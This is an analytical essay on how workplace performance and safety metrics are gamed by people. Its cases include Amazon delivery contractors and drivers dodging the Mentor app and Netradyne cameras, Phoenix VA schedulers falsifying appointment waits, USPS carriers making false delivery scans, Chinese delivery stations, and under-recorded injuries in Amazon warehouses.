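The clearest case of contractors gaming a safety metric involves Mentor, an app made by eDriving. It used the sensors in a driver's phone to record acceleration, braking, cornering, speeding and phone use, and combined them into a safe-driving score between 100 and 850. According to VICE's *Amazon Drivers Are Instructed to Drive Recklessly to Meet Delivery Quotas*, contractors could earn certain bonuses only if their drivers averaged more than 800. Persistently low scores could also put a contractor's routes at risk. Amazon required drivers to stay logged in to the app for the whole shift.

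In mid-2021 VICE reported that delivery contractors had told drivers in New York, Texas, Michigan, Tennessee and Georgia to log off the app partway through the shift, put the phone in airplane mode or turn it off. Five drivers said they first had to leave the app running for a few hours, apparently because a partial record would look less suspicious than none.

VICE also obtained messages from dispatchers. In May 2020, one near Atlanta told drivers on ten-hour shifts to log in for "at least 2 hours no more no less". Another told a driver in Romulus, Michigan, whose shift began at 7:20, that the team signed out at 11 every day, and urged him to pick up the pace. The driver said his employer constantly pressed him to finish a ten-hour shift in seven hours. The employer did not return VICE's calls.

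A Nashville driver said that while the app was recording, drivers slowed down, wore seatbelts, switched on their hazard lights and turned off the engine at stops. Once the app was off, nothing tracked their speed or how fast they took corners. Because contractors chose which hours Amazon would see, they could get good scores from good driving during those hours, without falsifying any data.

Some drivers signed out on their own initiative. A man in Rosemead, California, said he turned the app off around lunch every day and worried constantly about his quotas. A woman in Buffalo said the app had recorded phone distractions when she had not touched the phone. Drivers like these benefited from signing out, and an owner who ignored it was tacitly colluding with them. The Romulus driver, who gained very little, said he complied to avoid friction and that the work left him stressed and angry.

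Suppose a contractor has 30 drivers and, for simplicity, that each driver's score is the average over the hours the app records. At first, all 30 stay logged in for ten hours and drive well enough to score 780, so the contractor misses the threshold and gets no bonus. The dispatcher then tells them to drive very carefully for two hours and sign out. The careful driving scores 830 but leaves them behind schedule, so they speed for the remaining eight hours, which would have scored 720 if the app had recorded it.

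| Invented example | Hours 1–2 | Hours 3–10 | Score that Amazon receives | True average for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App on all day | 780 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| Sign-out after two hours | 830 | 720 (unrecorded) | 830 | 742 |

The recorded score rises by 50 points while the true average falls by 38. Not every driver has to take part. If 13 sign out early and the other 17 carry on as before, the fleet's recorded average is about 802, which is enough for the bonus.

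An Amazon spokesperson called the conduct VICE described unacceptable and said it was misleading to suggest that drivers needed to behave this way. She said more than 90% of drivers finished before the scheduled time while following all safety procedures, but Amazon did not explain how it had measured this. If Amazon relied on Mentor to judge whether drivers followed the procedures, it would have no data for the hours after a driver signed out. The figure also covers only part of the complaint, because a contractor may want a driver to finish a reasonable ten-hour Amazon route in seven hours.

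After VICE asked for comment, at least one delivery station told drivers that their pay would rise and that driving scores would no longer count towards bonuses. But Mentor was still part of the contractors' scorecard VICE described that September.

It is not known how common the sign-outs were. VICE's evidence covers a small number of contractors in a programme that had about 2,000 in the United States in 2021, and drivers with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. But dispatchers hundreds of miles apart gave much the same order and treated it as routine, so a single rogue office is an unlikely explanation. Log-in records would probably show how common the practice was, because a ten-hour shift with two hours of data is easy to spot. Neither Amazon nor eDriving, whose chief executive declined to comment, gave VICE a count.

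### Defects that stayed out of the app

Drivers also had to inspect their vans every day and report problems in the app. Two told VICE that their contractors had instructed them to leave damage and safety defects out of the app and report them only to the contractor. If a defect was reported in the app, Amazon would ground the van and the contractor would lose a route.

One of the two, Leonard Hodges, drove in Houston until early 2020. He said his van's roof leaked, its tyre pressure was low and its side door had been broken for months. When he complained about a failed turn signal, his manager texted him not to record the fault and promised to fix the signal by morning. A repair that quick would have exposed him and other road users to the fault for only a day or so, but the broken door suggests that other repairs took much longer.

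Contractors may also have limited control over how quickly they can fix a van. Records in Ervin's case show that Amazon decides which vendors they may use, even for oil changes and tyre rotations. But contractors who hide defects take a serious risk. From late 2022, Amazon alleged breaches by Ervin that included letting vans stay on the road when they should have been out of service. He says the allegations rested on faulty information or Amazon's own mistakes.

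The October 2025 scorecard added a measure called Fleet Execution, which rewards contractors for sending out every van at least once every 14 days, excluding grounded vans. An honest defect report should therefore not lower this part of the score. But the contractor still loses the route when a van is grounded, so it still has its original reason not to report defects.

### What the cameras changed

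In February 2021 Amazon announced that it would install cameras made by Netradyne, and by September it had fitted them in more than half of its US delivery fleet. Each camera has four lenses and records footage when its software detects an event such as a missed stop sign or a distracted driver. Amazon and the contractor can both see the footage. The cameras also track speed, braking and turns, so a driver in a van with a working camera can no longer hide speeding by signing out of Mentor. In 2021 some vans had both systems and others still had only Mentor.

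Some drivers covered the camera lenses. One in Shepherdsville, Kentucky, told VICE that most drivers at his company used stickers because the cameras went off all day and gave people terrible scores for things they had not done. He said managers never told drivers to cover the lenses, but didn't ask about it either.

Amazon may since have made covering cameras much riskier. The Truthout article quotes a message, again from Reddit, in which a contractor's supervisor warned drivers that Amazon now records every time an operable camera is not working and which driver was in the van. The supervisor said that drivers who pass a certain threshold can never work for an Amazon company again. If so, the driver is penalized even if a manager had tolerated the stickers. There is no public count of covered cameras, so it is unclear how many drivers still cover them.

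Other drivers changed how they stopped at intersections where a bush or tree blocks the view from the stop line. A driver who stopped further forward to see past it could get a violation. Several drivers told VICE that they now stopped twice, once for the camera and once to look for traffic. The first stop protects their scores but adds little safety, and it takes time from an already tight schedule.

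Amazon told VICE in 2021 that, since it had installed the cameras, accidents had fallen by 48%, sign and signal violations by 77%, distracted driving by 75% and driving without a seatbelt by 60%. According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, part of the 77% fall may come from drivers who learned to avoid false alarms, sometimes by driving less safely. The same doubt applies to any event that the camera counts and Amazon scores. The fall in accidents is better evidence, because drivers can less easily avoid a collision just by learning what triggers the camera. But Amazon gave VICE no accident counts, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

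### Disputed events

A false alert lowers the contractor's score and may cost the driver a bonus, so both have reason to get it removed. Amazon told VICE that its employees manually reviewed every event a contractor appealed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*, Amazon also said that a successful appeal removed the event from the scorecard. But Amazon said that only the contractor, not the driver, could ask it for the video, according to the cybersecurity news site Threatpost.

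Four drivers and an owner told VICE that contractors usually could not get an event overturned. The owner considered appeals futile because there were so many events to review each week and so little chance of success. A driver in Los Angeles said his company emailed Amazon on his behalf and received no reply. A driver in Oklahoma said his company responded to events with an angry phone call and would not consider an appeal without clear evidence.

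Drivers now seem able to dispute events more directly, at least at some contractors. Top Priority's drivers file their own appeals in Netradyne's app, and Amazon told Eidelson in 2026 that both contractors and drivers can dispute events. Neither company gives a success rate. Contractors that can spare somebody to review footage probably get more false events removed than those that can't. If so, the safety score partly reflects how much staff time a contractor has for reviewing footage.

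### Crashes, injuries and traffic tickets

Crash and injury records are the natural place to check whether contractors were improving their scores by making the driving worse. The available figures are patchy, and most come from parties to the dispute over Amazon's use of contractors. Amazon announced in September 2026 that serious crashes were down more than 23%, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Invests $1.9 Billion in Delivery Safety and Pay* (2026), but gave no starting year or number of crashes. The announcement also promoted Amazon's spending on contractors while the company was lobbying against a New York City bill that would make it hire drivers directly.

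Amazon also says that its recordable injury rate in US courier and express delivery fell by 59% over the six years to 2025. A recordable injury is one that needs more than basic first aid. It is unclear whether the rate covers drivers on contractors' payrolls, and Amazon gives no separate rate for them.

MS NOW's opinion piece *Amazon promises ‘big deals’ — but not for delivery workers* gives a much bleaker figure, citing a study that found nearly one in five Amazon drivers were injured at work in 2021. The writer, who co-wrote the Shift Project's critical report on Amazon's contractor model, does not name the study. The figure is hard to give much weight without knowing who compiled it or how they counted drivers and injuries.

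New York City's traffic tickets are a more independent record, although the group that compiled them, the Alliance for a Greater New York, is labour-aligned and wants to change Amazon's hiring practices. It mapped tickets issued to Amazon-associated vans from July 2021 to June 2025. Streetsblog New York City's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Routinely Speed, Block Bus And Bike Lanes* (2026) gives the total as 14,290 in one place and 14,920 in another. About two-thirds of the tickets were for blocking bus lanes, kerbs, emergency access or space for cyclists and pedestrians. Another 2,162 were for speeding in school zones.

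That pattern fits drivers' complaints that they have no time to look for parking. But the totals do not show whether Amazon's drivers break the rules more often than other delivery drivers, because they include neither the number of vans nor a comparison with other companies. They also do not show whether a dispatcher's instructions, Amazon's routes or the city's lack of parking was to blame.

Drivers can avoid the monitoring behind the scorecard by signing out of an app or putting a sticker over a lens, but neither stops a speed camera outside a school from photographing the van. Amazon could match the speeding tickets to its contractors' safety scores. If contractors with excellent scores got as many tickets per van as those with poor scores, the scores would be an unreliable guide to how their drivers behave on the road.

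## Supervisors who change the record on workers' behalf

Amazon's devices now record much of what its drivers do, but in many other workplaces a supervisor enters the data, decides when the clock starts or corrects what a worker has entered. Supervisors are usually scored on their workers' combined results, so one false entry can protect both the worker and the supervisor.

Suppose a postal carrier returns in the evening with five parcels that she ran out of time to deliver. If the record still shows them as out for delivery, she has to explain herself, and five failures count against her supervisor's office. If her supervisor scans them as "no secure location available", the failures disappear from the record. Unlike the driver in Tirole's model, the carrier doesn't have to pay her supervisor for his help, because he gains from the false scan too. The scan harms the five customers, who have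 no say in it.

A supervisor can also improve a figure by choosing when activity is recorded, as Amazon's dispatchers did when they told drivers to sign out of Mentor after two hours. The example from US veterans' hospitals is the best documented, because inspectors questioned the staff and read their emails.

### Waiting times at the veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In the years before 2014, its target was to see patients within 14 days. Clerks called schedulers booked the appointments, and their supervisors, the hospital director and headquarters all relied on the dates the schedulers typed in.

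The official wait for an established patient ran from the "desired date", when the patient wanted to be seen, to the date of the appointment. If a veteran phoned on 1 March, wanted to come as soon as possible and got the first free slot, on 20 May, the true wait would be 80 days. But the scheduler could find the free slot, ask the veteran whether it would do, and then enter 20 May as the desired date, which would make the recorded wait zero.

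The VA's inspector general investigated the hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, in *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). Inspectors asked 40 schedulers and supervisors in primary care how they chose the desired date. Ten used the date the patient wanted. The other 30 used the doctor's availability or the next free appointment, and ten of those 30 said someone had taught them to. Phoenix's official data for fiscal year 2013 showed a wait of zero days for 66% of established patients' primary care appointments.

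Supervisors also had schedulers change dates already in the system, using a report of appointments with waits of more than 14 days. Of 34 schedulers and supervisors who knew of the report, 11 told inspectors that they had "fixed" appointments on it or had instructions to. They booked the same patient again for the same day and hour, but with a later desired date. Supervisors described this as correcting errors, although one said he had told schedulers to bring the wait under 14 days.

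New patients required a different method, because their recorded wait began only when a scheduler created the appointment or put them on the official electronic waiting list. Staff could shorten the recorded wait by delaying that step. Inspectors asked 55 staff, and 28 had printed out patients' details or received such printouts. Some kept the sheets in their desks for weeks, and one scheduler had about 200 in April 2013. Inspectors found more than 3,500 veterans waiting for an appointment who were not on the official list.

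The inspectors counted each patient's true wait from the earliest sign that the patient had wanted care. The first two rows below come from a sample of 226 new patients in the interim report, VA OIG's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014). The other two compare the director's claims with estimates from the final report.

| Primary care in Phoenix, fiscal year 2013 | Official figure or director's claim | Inspectors' figure |
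|---|---|---|
| Average wait of new patients | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days (August) | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the desired date (June to August) | 86% | 59% |

At least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some care from the Phoenix system, for example in the emergency room, so not all of them went 115 days without seeing anyone.

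### The Phoenix director's bonus

The director in Phoenix, Sharon Helman, had made access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal", and posters around the hospital showed which clinics were meeting it. She cited the improved figures in her self-assessment for 2013. She received a 1.5% raise, to $172,449, and an award of $8,495 based on her rating. VA rescinded both during the investigation.

Doctors had a stake as well, because their performance pay depended partly on the wait for their third-next free appointment. This is a common measure because the first two openings may just be cancellations. A doctor could shorten this wait by leaving slots empty, which required no false entries. In February 2013 a colleague noticed that one doctor seemed to have openings within a day or two despite a long backlog, and that most of his 8 a.m. slots went unused.

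According to VA OIG, executives and senior clinical staff in Phoenix knew that staff were using improper scheduling practices. In April 2012, Helman told supervisors at a meeting that she wanted everyone to be very ethical, and that they should tell someone if she ever asked them to break a rule. In July 2013, an analyst objected to the hospital's announcement of "extraordinary" progress because veterans were waiting six weeks on a list before anyone called to book their appointments. An ethics consultation that month recommended publishing the number of people on the list alongside the successes. The hospital did not publish it at the time, saying that some clinics were still setting up the list.

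The inspectors examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. The hospital also had too few appointments. Recording the true dates would not have solved that problem by itself, but it would have shown headquarters how large the shortage was.

### The national audit

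VA sent its own managers to 731 hospitals and clinics in May and June 2014 to find out whether Phoenix was unusual. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Access Audit* (2014), 13% of the 3,036 schedulers who answered the question felt that their facility had instructed them to enter a desired date other than the one the veteran asked for. At least one respondent reported this in 107 of the 140 hospital systems. But more than a quarter of respondents reported it in only 20 systems, and no system had more than three-quarters report it.

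The 13% is a poor measure of fraud. VA's rules sometimes allowed a doctor's preferred date to override the patient's, and the question did not separate those cases. The auditors had not tested the questionnaire beforehand. They asked one question, about keeping requests outside the official systems, twice within minutes, and agreement between the two sets of answers was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some schedulers said they had misunderstood the policy until a recent training course. But the survey could also have missed some orders, because some staff feared discipline and were reluctant to take part.

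The schedulers' explanations give clearer evidence of pressure. At 90 clinic sites, staff described altering desired dates that were already in the system, and almost all said supervisors had told them to. Staff at 24 sites felt threatened or coerced. At two sites, staff reported being reprimanded in writing for refusing to enter false dates or for raising concerns. At most of these sites, only one person made such a report, and the auditors did not verify it.

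The practice could also spread without a new order. In a separate inquiry by the Department of Veterans Affairs, a scheduler said that staff at the clinic in Austin, Texas, had trained him to "zero out" waits. He later worked in San Antonio, where nobody told him to continue, but he assumed the managers there wanted him to.

### Parcels that reach the customer only on the record

A US Postal Service carrier is supposed to scan each parcel at the customer's address. The Postal Service calls this a stop-the-clock scan because it marks when the carrier delivered the parcel or tried to. Offices used to have an end-of-day report listing every parcel that had gone out but had no such scan. The report was meant to show supervisors which scans were missing, but they could also clear the list by scanning the parcels in the office.

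The US Postal Service inspector general's *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017) used location data from the scanners. Carriers and other staff made more than 2 billion scans between July and December 2016. The auditors examined the 25.5 million made between 7 p.m. and the carrier's departure the next morning, and classed 1.9 million as improper because the scanner was at the delivery office. About 1.1 million of the improper scans were made in the evening, after the carriers had returned.

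That is roughly one scan in a thousand. The true rate could be higher, because the auditors did not count office scans made during delivery hours and another 8.3 million scans had no location data. It could also be lower, because some of the 1.9 million parcels reached their destination. At one office, a single customer accounted for 2,383 of the 4,088 scans, and carriers often scanned large deliveries in bulk before leaving. Postal managers objected that the auditors had ignored legitimate reasons for scanning in the office. The auditors answered that they had already excluded items such as post office box deliveries and held mail.

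The auditors visited 12 delivery offices and found that at seven, carriers and supervisors had entered stop-the-clock scans for undelivered parcels listed on the end-of-day report. They could have used a truthful code, "Delivery Delay", which notified the customer that the parcel was late and kept the clock running. Supervisors at six offices did not use it. Some had never heard of it, and others could not use it because officials in one district had removed it, thinking it would encourage carriers to bring parcels back. Staff typically recorded a blocked mailbox or an absent recipient instead.

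Records could also be false even when parcels had been delivered. When a scanner broke down on the route, some carriers photographed the barcodes with their own phones and scanned the photographs back at the office, so the record gave the wrong time and place. Staff were supposed to type in the real delivery time, but they avoided this because the performance report counted manual entries as failures, which could lower the office's score in a national assessment.

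FreightWaves' *USPS responds to claims of its handling of late mail* quotes a letter from the inspector general's office to US senators. The office had learned that staff scanned parcels as undeliverable to stop the clock on delivery time. Four employees admitted failing to report delayed mail, and one of them reported manipulating data at management's direction. Managers apparently denied this. The letter concerns particular employees, so it can't show how often supervisors gave such orders.

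False scans remained a problem after the 2017 audit. EcommerceBytes' *OIG to USPS* covers an alert that the inspector general issued after reviewing 25 offices in the 2019 fiscal year. In February 2025, carriers made about 1.1 million stop-the-clock scans at their delivery offices, according to USPS OIG's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025). This figure doesn't show that the practice has grown since 2016, because auditors then counted only scans made outside delivery hours.

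The same review found fewer improper scans at 58 of 72 offices that auditors had visited before. Part of that improvement may be chance, because auditors had picked offices with poor figures, which tend to move back towards the average. Delayed mail, which managers count and enter themselves, showed no such improvement. Auditors returned to 21 of the offices in early 2025 and found 133,863 delayed items at 20 of them, which had reported 37,392. Ten of the 20 had reported none, nine had reported too few and one had reported the right number.

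Local managers blamed a lack of time, unfamiliarity with the rules and other priorities, so much of the undercount may be neglect. But undercounting late mail makes an office look better, so its manager has little reason to correct it. National managers disagreed with the finding, partly because the auditors had focused on underperforming offices. Scanning may have improved more because a scanner records its location, while nothing automatically checks a manager's count of late mail.

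### Delivery stations in China

In Chinese food delivery, a supervisor can work for a different company from the one that keeps the record. The sector has 11 to 12 million drivers, according to *Gendered Organisation of Platform Food Delivery Work in China* (2026), and Meituan, the largest platform, has more than seven million of them. Some drivers choose their own hours through the app, while others work, mostly full-time, for outside companies that run delivery stations. Station drivers cover an area of about three kilometres and take orders from the platform's software, but they also answer to a supervisor every day.

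The platform sets the delivery times. In an article published by the True Story Award, a journalism prize, Jin Zhuangzhuang, who supervised a Meituan station for three years, recalled three notices of "increased speed" between 2016 and 2019. The time limit for one Meituan driver's trip in Chongqing fell from 50 minutes to 35. Drivers told The Nation that the platforms dock their pay or suspend them for even one late order.

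These penalties give a rider a good reason to welcome a false entry. Suppose a rider is going to arrive three minutes after his 30-minute limit. His station manager has told him to press "delivered" as the limit approaches and keep riding. The rider keeps his pay, the station keeps its punctuality score, and the customer gets the meal a few minutes after the app records its arrival. The platform could catch him if his phone also transmits its location.

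The manager's false entry protects the rider and does little harm to the customer, but it may make later work harder for every rider at the station. If the platform bases future time limits on past deliveries, recording a 33-minute trip as 30 minutes will leave riders with less time than they need, even those who recorded their deliveries honestly.

Accounts from inside the stations show that supervisors do not always use their discretion to help riders. Chuang (2020), introducing its translation of a Chinese magazine investigation, notes that the delivery algorithms need human intervention to function. A supervisor at Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, admitted that people intervened to make conditions harder for riders, which is pressure transfer. Neither his account nor Jin's establishes how often managers rescue late orders. Riders can move to another station, often in the same zone, so a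 short-staffed manager has some reason to protect them.

Softer penalties would not necessarily stop the false entries. If the platform ended fines for lateness but still scored the station on punctuality, only the manager would still gain when a rider pressed the button early. He could restore the rider's motive by giving worse shifts to anyone with late orders. Replacing the fine with a punctuality bonus would change even less, because losing a five-yuan bonus costs a rider as much as a five-yuan fine. To remove the shared motive, the platform would have to stop rewarding either of them for the recorded time, or allow enough time for the trip.

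### Consent, harm and discovery

Whether workers consented is harder to determine than whether they benefited. A carrier who clears her own missed parcels presumably does so willingly, but a scheduler may need protection only because of her supervisor. At one VA site, each supervisor received a list of schedulers who had exceeded the 14-day goal, and schedulers automatically changed the dates to keep their names off it. They gained relief from pressure that their supervisors applied, whereas the director in Phoenix gained several thousand dollars. The schedulers who had learned the wrong method in training may not have known it was wrong, so they may not have knowingly consented.

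Patients and customers had no say in any of these cases, and the harm to them varied widely. A meal a few minutes late is a nuisance. A false note about a blocked mailbox may send a customer looking for a fault that doesn't exist. In Phoenix, a sick person whose request was left on paper in a drawer could go months without a doctor, and staff might forget the request altogether.

Outsiders found the false entries when they could compare them with other evidence. At the Postal Service, they used customers' complaints and location data from the scanners. In Phoenix, inspectors could compare appointment dates with medical records, but staff had destroyed the printouts after putting patients on the official list. The inspectors could no longer work out how long those veterans had really waited, or confirm that all of them had received an appointment.

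VA had been warned repeatedly. A headquarters memorandum described many of the methods in April 2010, and regional reviewers reported problems in Phoenix in January 2012 and May 2013. That same May, headquarters waived the annual requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed the scheduling rules. Directors had resisted signing because they feared that the inspector general might later find their results inaccurate. They filled in a checklist instead, on which Phoenix and 114 of the 127 other facilities reported that they were identifying and avoiding improper scheduling.

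A full investigation began only after whistleblowers, including a retired Phoenix doctor named Samuel Foote, came forward and Congress held a hearing in April 2014. After the national press reported the story, the inspector general received about 445 allegations of manipulated waiting times at other VA facilities.

Even when auditors can show that an entry is false, they may not know who made it. At the Postal Service, they had difficulty identifying who made 105 million scans in the second half of 2016, about 5% of the total, but they can still identify the office. When USPS OIG (2025) assessed delivery offices in southern California for inspection, it considered how many stop-the-clock scans each had made away from the delivery address. A supervisor who clears the day's missed parcels that way may now make an audit of the office more likely.

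## How warehouse injuries go unrecorded when sites face safety targets

A warehouse can often keep an injury out of its official figures without falsifying a record, because whether an injury counts depends partly on how it is treated. Under US rules, a strained shoulder usually doesn't count if the worker gets an ice pack, but it does if she gets physical therapy. The managers responsible for the site's injury rate can influence which treatment she gets.

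The most detailed account of this problem is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon's warehouses by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee. The committee was chaired by Bernie Sanders, a critic of Amazon who supports its workers' efforts to unionise. Over 18 months, the staff carried out 135 interviews and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon supplied 285 documents.

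### Which injuries count

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most larger employers to keep an injury log at each site. A work-related injury is recordable if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work, a transfer to another job or medical treatment beyond first aid. A few conditions, including a broken bone or a punctured eardrum, are recordable as soon as a doctor or other licensed health professional diagnoses them.

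The rule, eCFR's *General recording criteria*, lists 14 treatments that count only as first aid, including ice and heat. Several others on the list differ only slightly from treatments that make an injury recordable.

| First aid | Medical treatment |
|---|---|
| Over-the-counter medicine at its normal strength | The same medicine at prescription strength, if a professional recommends it |
| Bandages or butterfly strips | Stitches or staples |
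| An elastic wrap | A device with rigid stays |
| Massage | Physical therapy or chiropractic treatment |

The first-aid list sets no limit on how often a worker can receive first aid, and it applies no matter who gives the treatment. A visit to a doctor doesn't make an injury recordable if the doctor only examines the worker or orders an X-ray. But if the doctor recommends medical treatment, the employer has to record the injury even if the worker ignores the advice.

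An employer calculates the injury rate by multiplying a year's recordable injuries by 200,000 and dividing by the total hours worked at the site. A hundred people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours, so the result is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers.

Suppose a small delivery station has 150 full-time workers, who work 300,000 hours a year, and nine recordable injuries. Its rate is 9 × 200,000 / 300,000, or 6.0. If the company has set a target of 5.0, leaving two injuries off the log would lower the rate to 4.7. A larger site would have to omit more. The buildings that Amazon compares with large warehouses elsewhere average 1,400 employees. If all 1,400 worked full-time, a site with 84 recordable injuries would also have a rate of 6.0, and it would have to leave out 14, or just over one a month, to reach 5.0.

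### From the warehouse floor to the log

An injury can be missing from the figures for two reasons. Under-reporting means the worker never tells the employer, while under-recording means the employer knows about a recordable injury but leaves it off the log.

Workers often have reason not to report injuries. For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in treating workers. Of those surveyed, 67% said they had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. The same share knew of worksites that required a drug test after a reported injury, which labour representatives considered another deterrent.

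At Amazon, safety staff review video of an injury and sometimes re-enact it to find the cause. A warehouse safety manager told the Senate committee's staff that this was a good idea in theory, but that the purpose of many reviews was to blame the employee. One worker broke a finger at the end of a Friday shift and hoped it would heal over the weekend. After an urgent care centre found the fracture, her site's head of safety asked whether she had really hurt it at work. Colleagues who hear about that conversation may not report their own injuries.

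A worker who reports an injury usually tells a team manager first. One man with a sharp pain in his calf said his manager accused him of faking it and told him to get back to work. A clinic employee said managers sometimes came along with an injured worker and gave a different account of what had happened. Only work-related injuries go in the log, so if the manager persuades the clinic that a bad knee is due to age or an old injury, the site doesn't record it, however serious it is.

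Many Amazon warehouses have an on-site clinic, formerly called AMCARE, which typically employs emergency medical technicians, paramedics or athletic trainers, who may give first aid but not diagnose. Amazon's written procedure allows workers to ask for outside care at any time. But in an internal paper from October 2020, Amazon staff described sending a worker with a non-acute injury to a doctor on the first day as a "deviation from AMCARE policy". A 2022 slide presentation for one type of warehouse advised clinics on how to "prevent" such referrals. Another slide appears to count a case as successful treatment if the clinic avoids an outside doctor or a workers' compensation claim. That measure doesn't distinguish a worker who recovered from one who should have seen a doctor.

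Some clinics waited a fixed time before referring injured workers to a doctor. OSHA found in 2015 that Amazon's protocols allowed clinic staff to treat an injury for two weeks before a referral, and by 2018 the limit was three weeks. Several workers described a "21-day rule" that clinics applied regardless of symptoms. One man in Missouri twisted his leg and went to the clinic for ice every 90 minutes for two weeks. After 21 days he saw a doctor, and a scan showed a torn meniscus and two tears in a tendon.

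A safety manager told the committee's staff that the company wanted to keep injured workers in the building because "the minute someone gets sent out, it becomes recordable". He was exaggerating, because an examination or an X-ray alone doesn't put an injury on the log. But the X-ray may reveal a fracture, which must be recorded. Until someone diagnoses the fracture, the site may have no recordable injury, so delaying the diagnosis can lower its recorded injury rate without anyone lying.

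Managers can also put pressure on outside doctors. In GAO's survey, 53% of practitioners said company officials had pressed them to play down injuries, and 47% said workers had. More than a third said that officials or workers had asked them to give inadequate treatment to keep an injury off the log. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker to one provider after another until one certified that first aid was enough.

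Managers can also avoid a record by limiting lighter duties to the day of the injury. Suppose a packer strains her back on Monday morning and her manager gives her a seated job for the rest of the shift. If she returns to her usual job on Tuesday, the seated work doesn't make her injury recordable, because the rule exempts restrictions that apply only to the day of the injury. If she still needs the seated job on Tuesday, the site has to record the injury. The exemption is reasonable when a worker has recovered overnight, but a slide in the same 2022 presentation appears to recommend light duty on the day of injury only. A manager who follows that advice may send a worker back to her usual job before she is ready.

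The last decision is what to write in the injury report. A clinic employee in Kentucky said colleagues had complained about managers who reworded reports, for instance to add that the worker had been trained for the task. A former regional safety employee said safety leaders pressed clinics to "keep numbers down". Neither account mentions a bonus tied to the injury rate, so fear of a bad ranking or an angry call from headquarters may have been enough to motivate them.

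### How strong the case against Amazon is

The Senate committee's findings rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| A New York warehouse left 11 recordable injuries off its log in a month and a half | OSHA citation, December 2022 |
| A Texas warehouse listed only 7% of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable | OSHA warning letter, July 2023 |
| At least 20 sites had broken federal or state recordkeeping rules since 2022 | Committee staff's review of OSHA records |
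| Clinics had advice on preventing first-day referrals and limiting light duty to the day of injury | Slides from 2022, supplied by a worker |
| Safety leaders wanted fewer recordable injuries | Interviews with safety and clinic staff |

The New York citation is the most direct evidence of under-recording, because OSHA identified particular injuries that had needed more than first aid, though an employer can contest a citation. Even spread over a whole year, 11 omissions would lower the injury rate of a warehouse with 1,400 full-time workers by about 0.8 per 100 workers. The slides show what the company told some clinics, but not how many clinics followed the advice. The interviews explain the motive best, but most interviewees are anonymous, and volunteers with a grievance may be overrepresented.

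Amazon rejects the accusation. It says its clinics give only first aid, that employees can seek outside care at any time, and that the committee relied on unverified anecdotes from about 0.018% of Amazon's frontline workforce. It also says a six-month OSHA investigation of its recordkeeping found only small clerical errors. In Associated Press' *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024), a spokesperson said the investigation had found "no intentional, willful, or systemic errors".

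Eleven omissions in six weeks at one site are a lot for a clerical error, but an untrained or overworked record-keeper could still have caused them. Amazon argues that the committee based its sweeping claims about the clinics only on a citation at one warehouse. That argument leaves out several warning letters. OSHA also raised concerns about delayed referrals at warehouses in New Jersey, Florida, Texas and Missouri.

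The Texas figure may overstate the problem. Amazon logs every injury internally, including small cuts that the recording rule is meant to exclude. Early treatment can also keep a strain from becoming serious enough to record. A site that follows the rule could therefore have far more injuries in its own files than on its OSHA log, and nobody has established what percentage would be normal. Amazon calls comparisons based on its total injury rate a "red herring".

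OSHA had other reasons to be suspicious of the Texas site, however. The site's injury rate was much lower than those of comparable worksites. Its 2023 log was blank when the inspection began, although employees had been injured that year and employers must enter a recordable case within seven days. More than 10% of injuries had led to ten or more clinic visits for the same problem, which is unlikely if the injuries were small cuts.

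Those repeat visits may not have broken the recording rule. OSHA's guidance to employers describes repeated treatment of the same injury as medical care rather than first aid, but the recording rule lists ice as first aid and sets no limit on how many times a clinic can apply it. If a worker comes in for ice 20 times, the log may comply with the rule and still be a poor guide to how badly she was hurt.

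Amazon also says that in its US warehousing operations, the recordable injury rate fell by 39% over the six years to 2025 and the rate of injuries involving time off work fell by 79%. Under-recording alone wouldn't disprove this improvement, because if sites had always left out the same share of injuries, the percentage fall would still be accurate. The fall would be overstated only if sites had begun to leave out a larger share. The steeper fall in injuries involving time off is harder to interpret, because a site can reduce that rate by finding seated work for injured people who would otherwise stay at home. Those injuries remain recordable if the seated work lasts beyond the first day.

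### Missing injuries in other workplaces

Amazon's internal files include only injuries that somebody reported, so they can show under-recording but not under-reporting. The same limit applies to some of the wider research that compares employers' logs with other records. When a compensation claim has no match in the log, the employer usually knew about the injury. A worker who never reported an injury will appear in neither record, though a hospital may have treated him.

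By 2009, several studies had compared national injury statistics, which come from employers' logs, with workers' compensation claims, hospital discharge data and medical records, and GAO noted that they found discrepancies. Some of these had innocent explanations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the national figures, traced part of the gap to compensated cases without days away from work and to claims that arrived after the end of the year. Researchers also told GAO that some record-keepers wrongly assume they should log an injury only if it qualifies for compensation.

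An earlier GAO review, conducted in 1987 and 1988, covered two studies in which about a quarter of employers had under-recorded injuries or illnesses. None of the studies in that review gave a reliable national estimate.

Employers must report amputations, hospital admissions and the loss of an eye directly to OSHA. A 2018 audit by the Labor Department's inspector general estimated that half of these injuries went unreported, according to Texas Public Radio's *Workplace amputations are on the rise* (2026). No clinic could pass off an amputation as first aid, so many employers may have failed to report because they didn't know about the requirement or neglected it. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the unreported injuries were missing from the employers' own logs.

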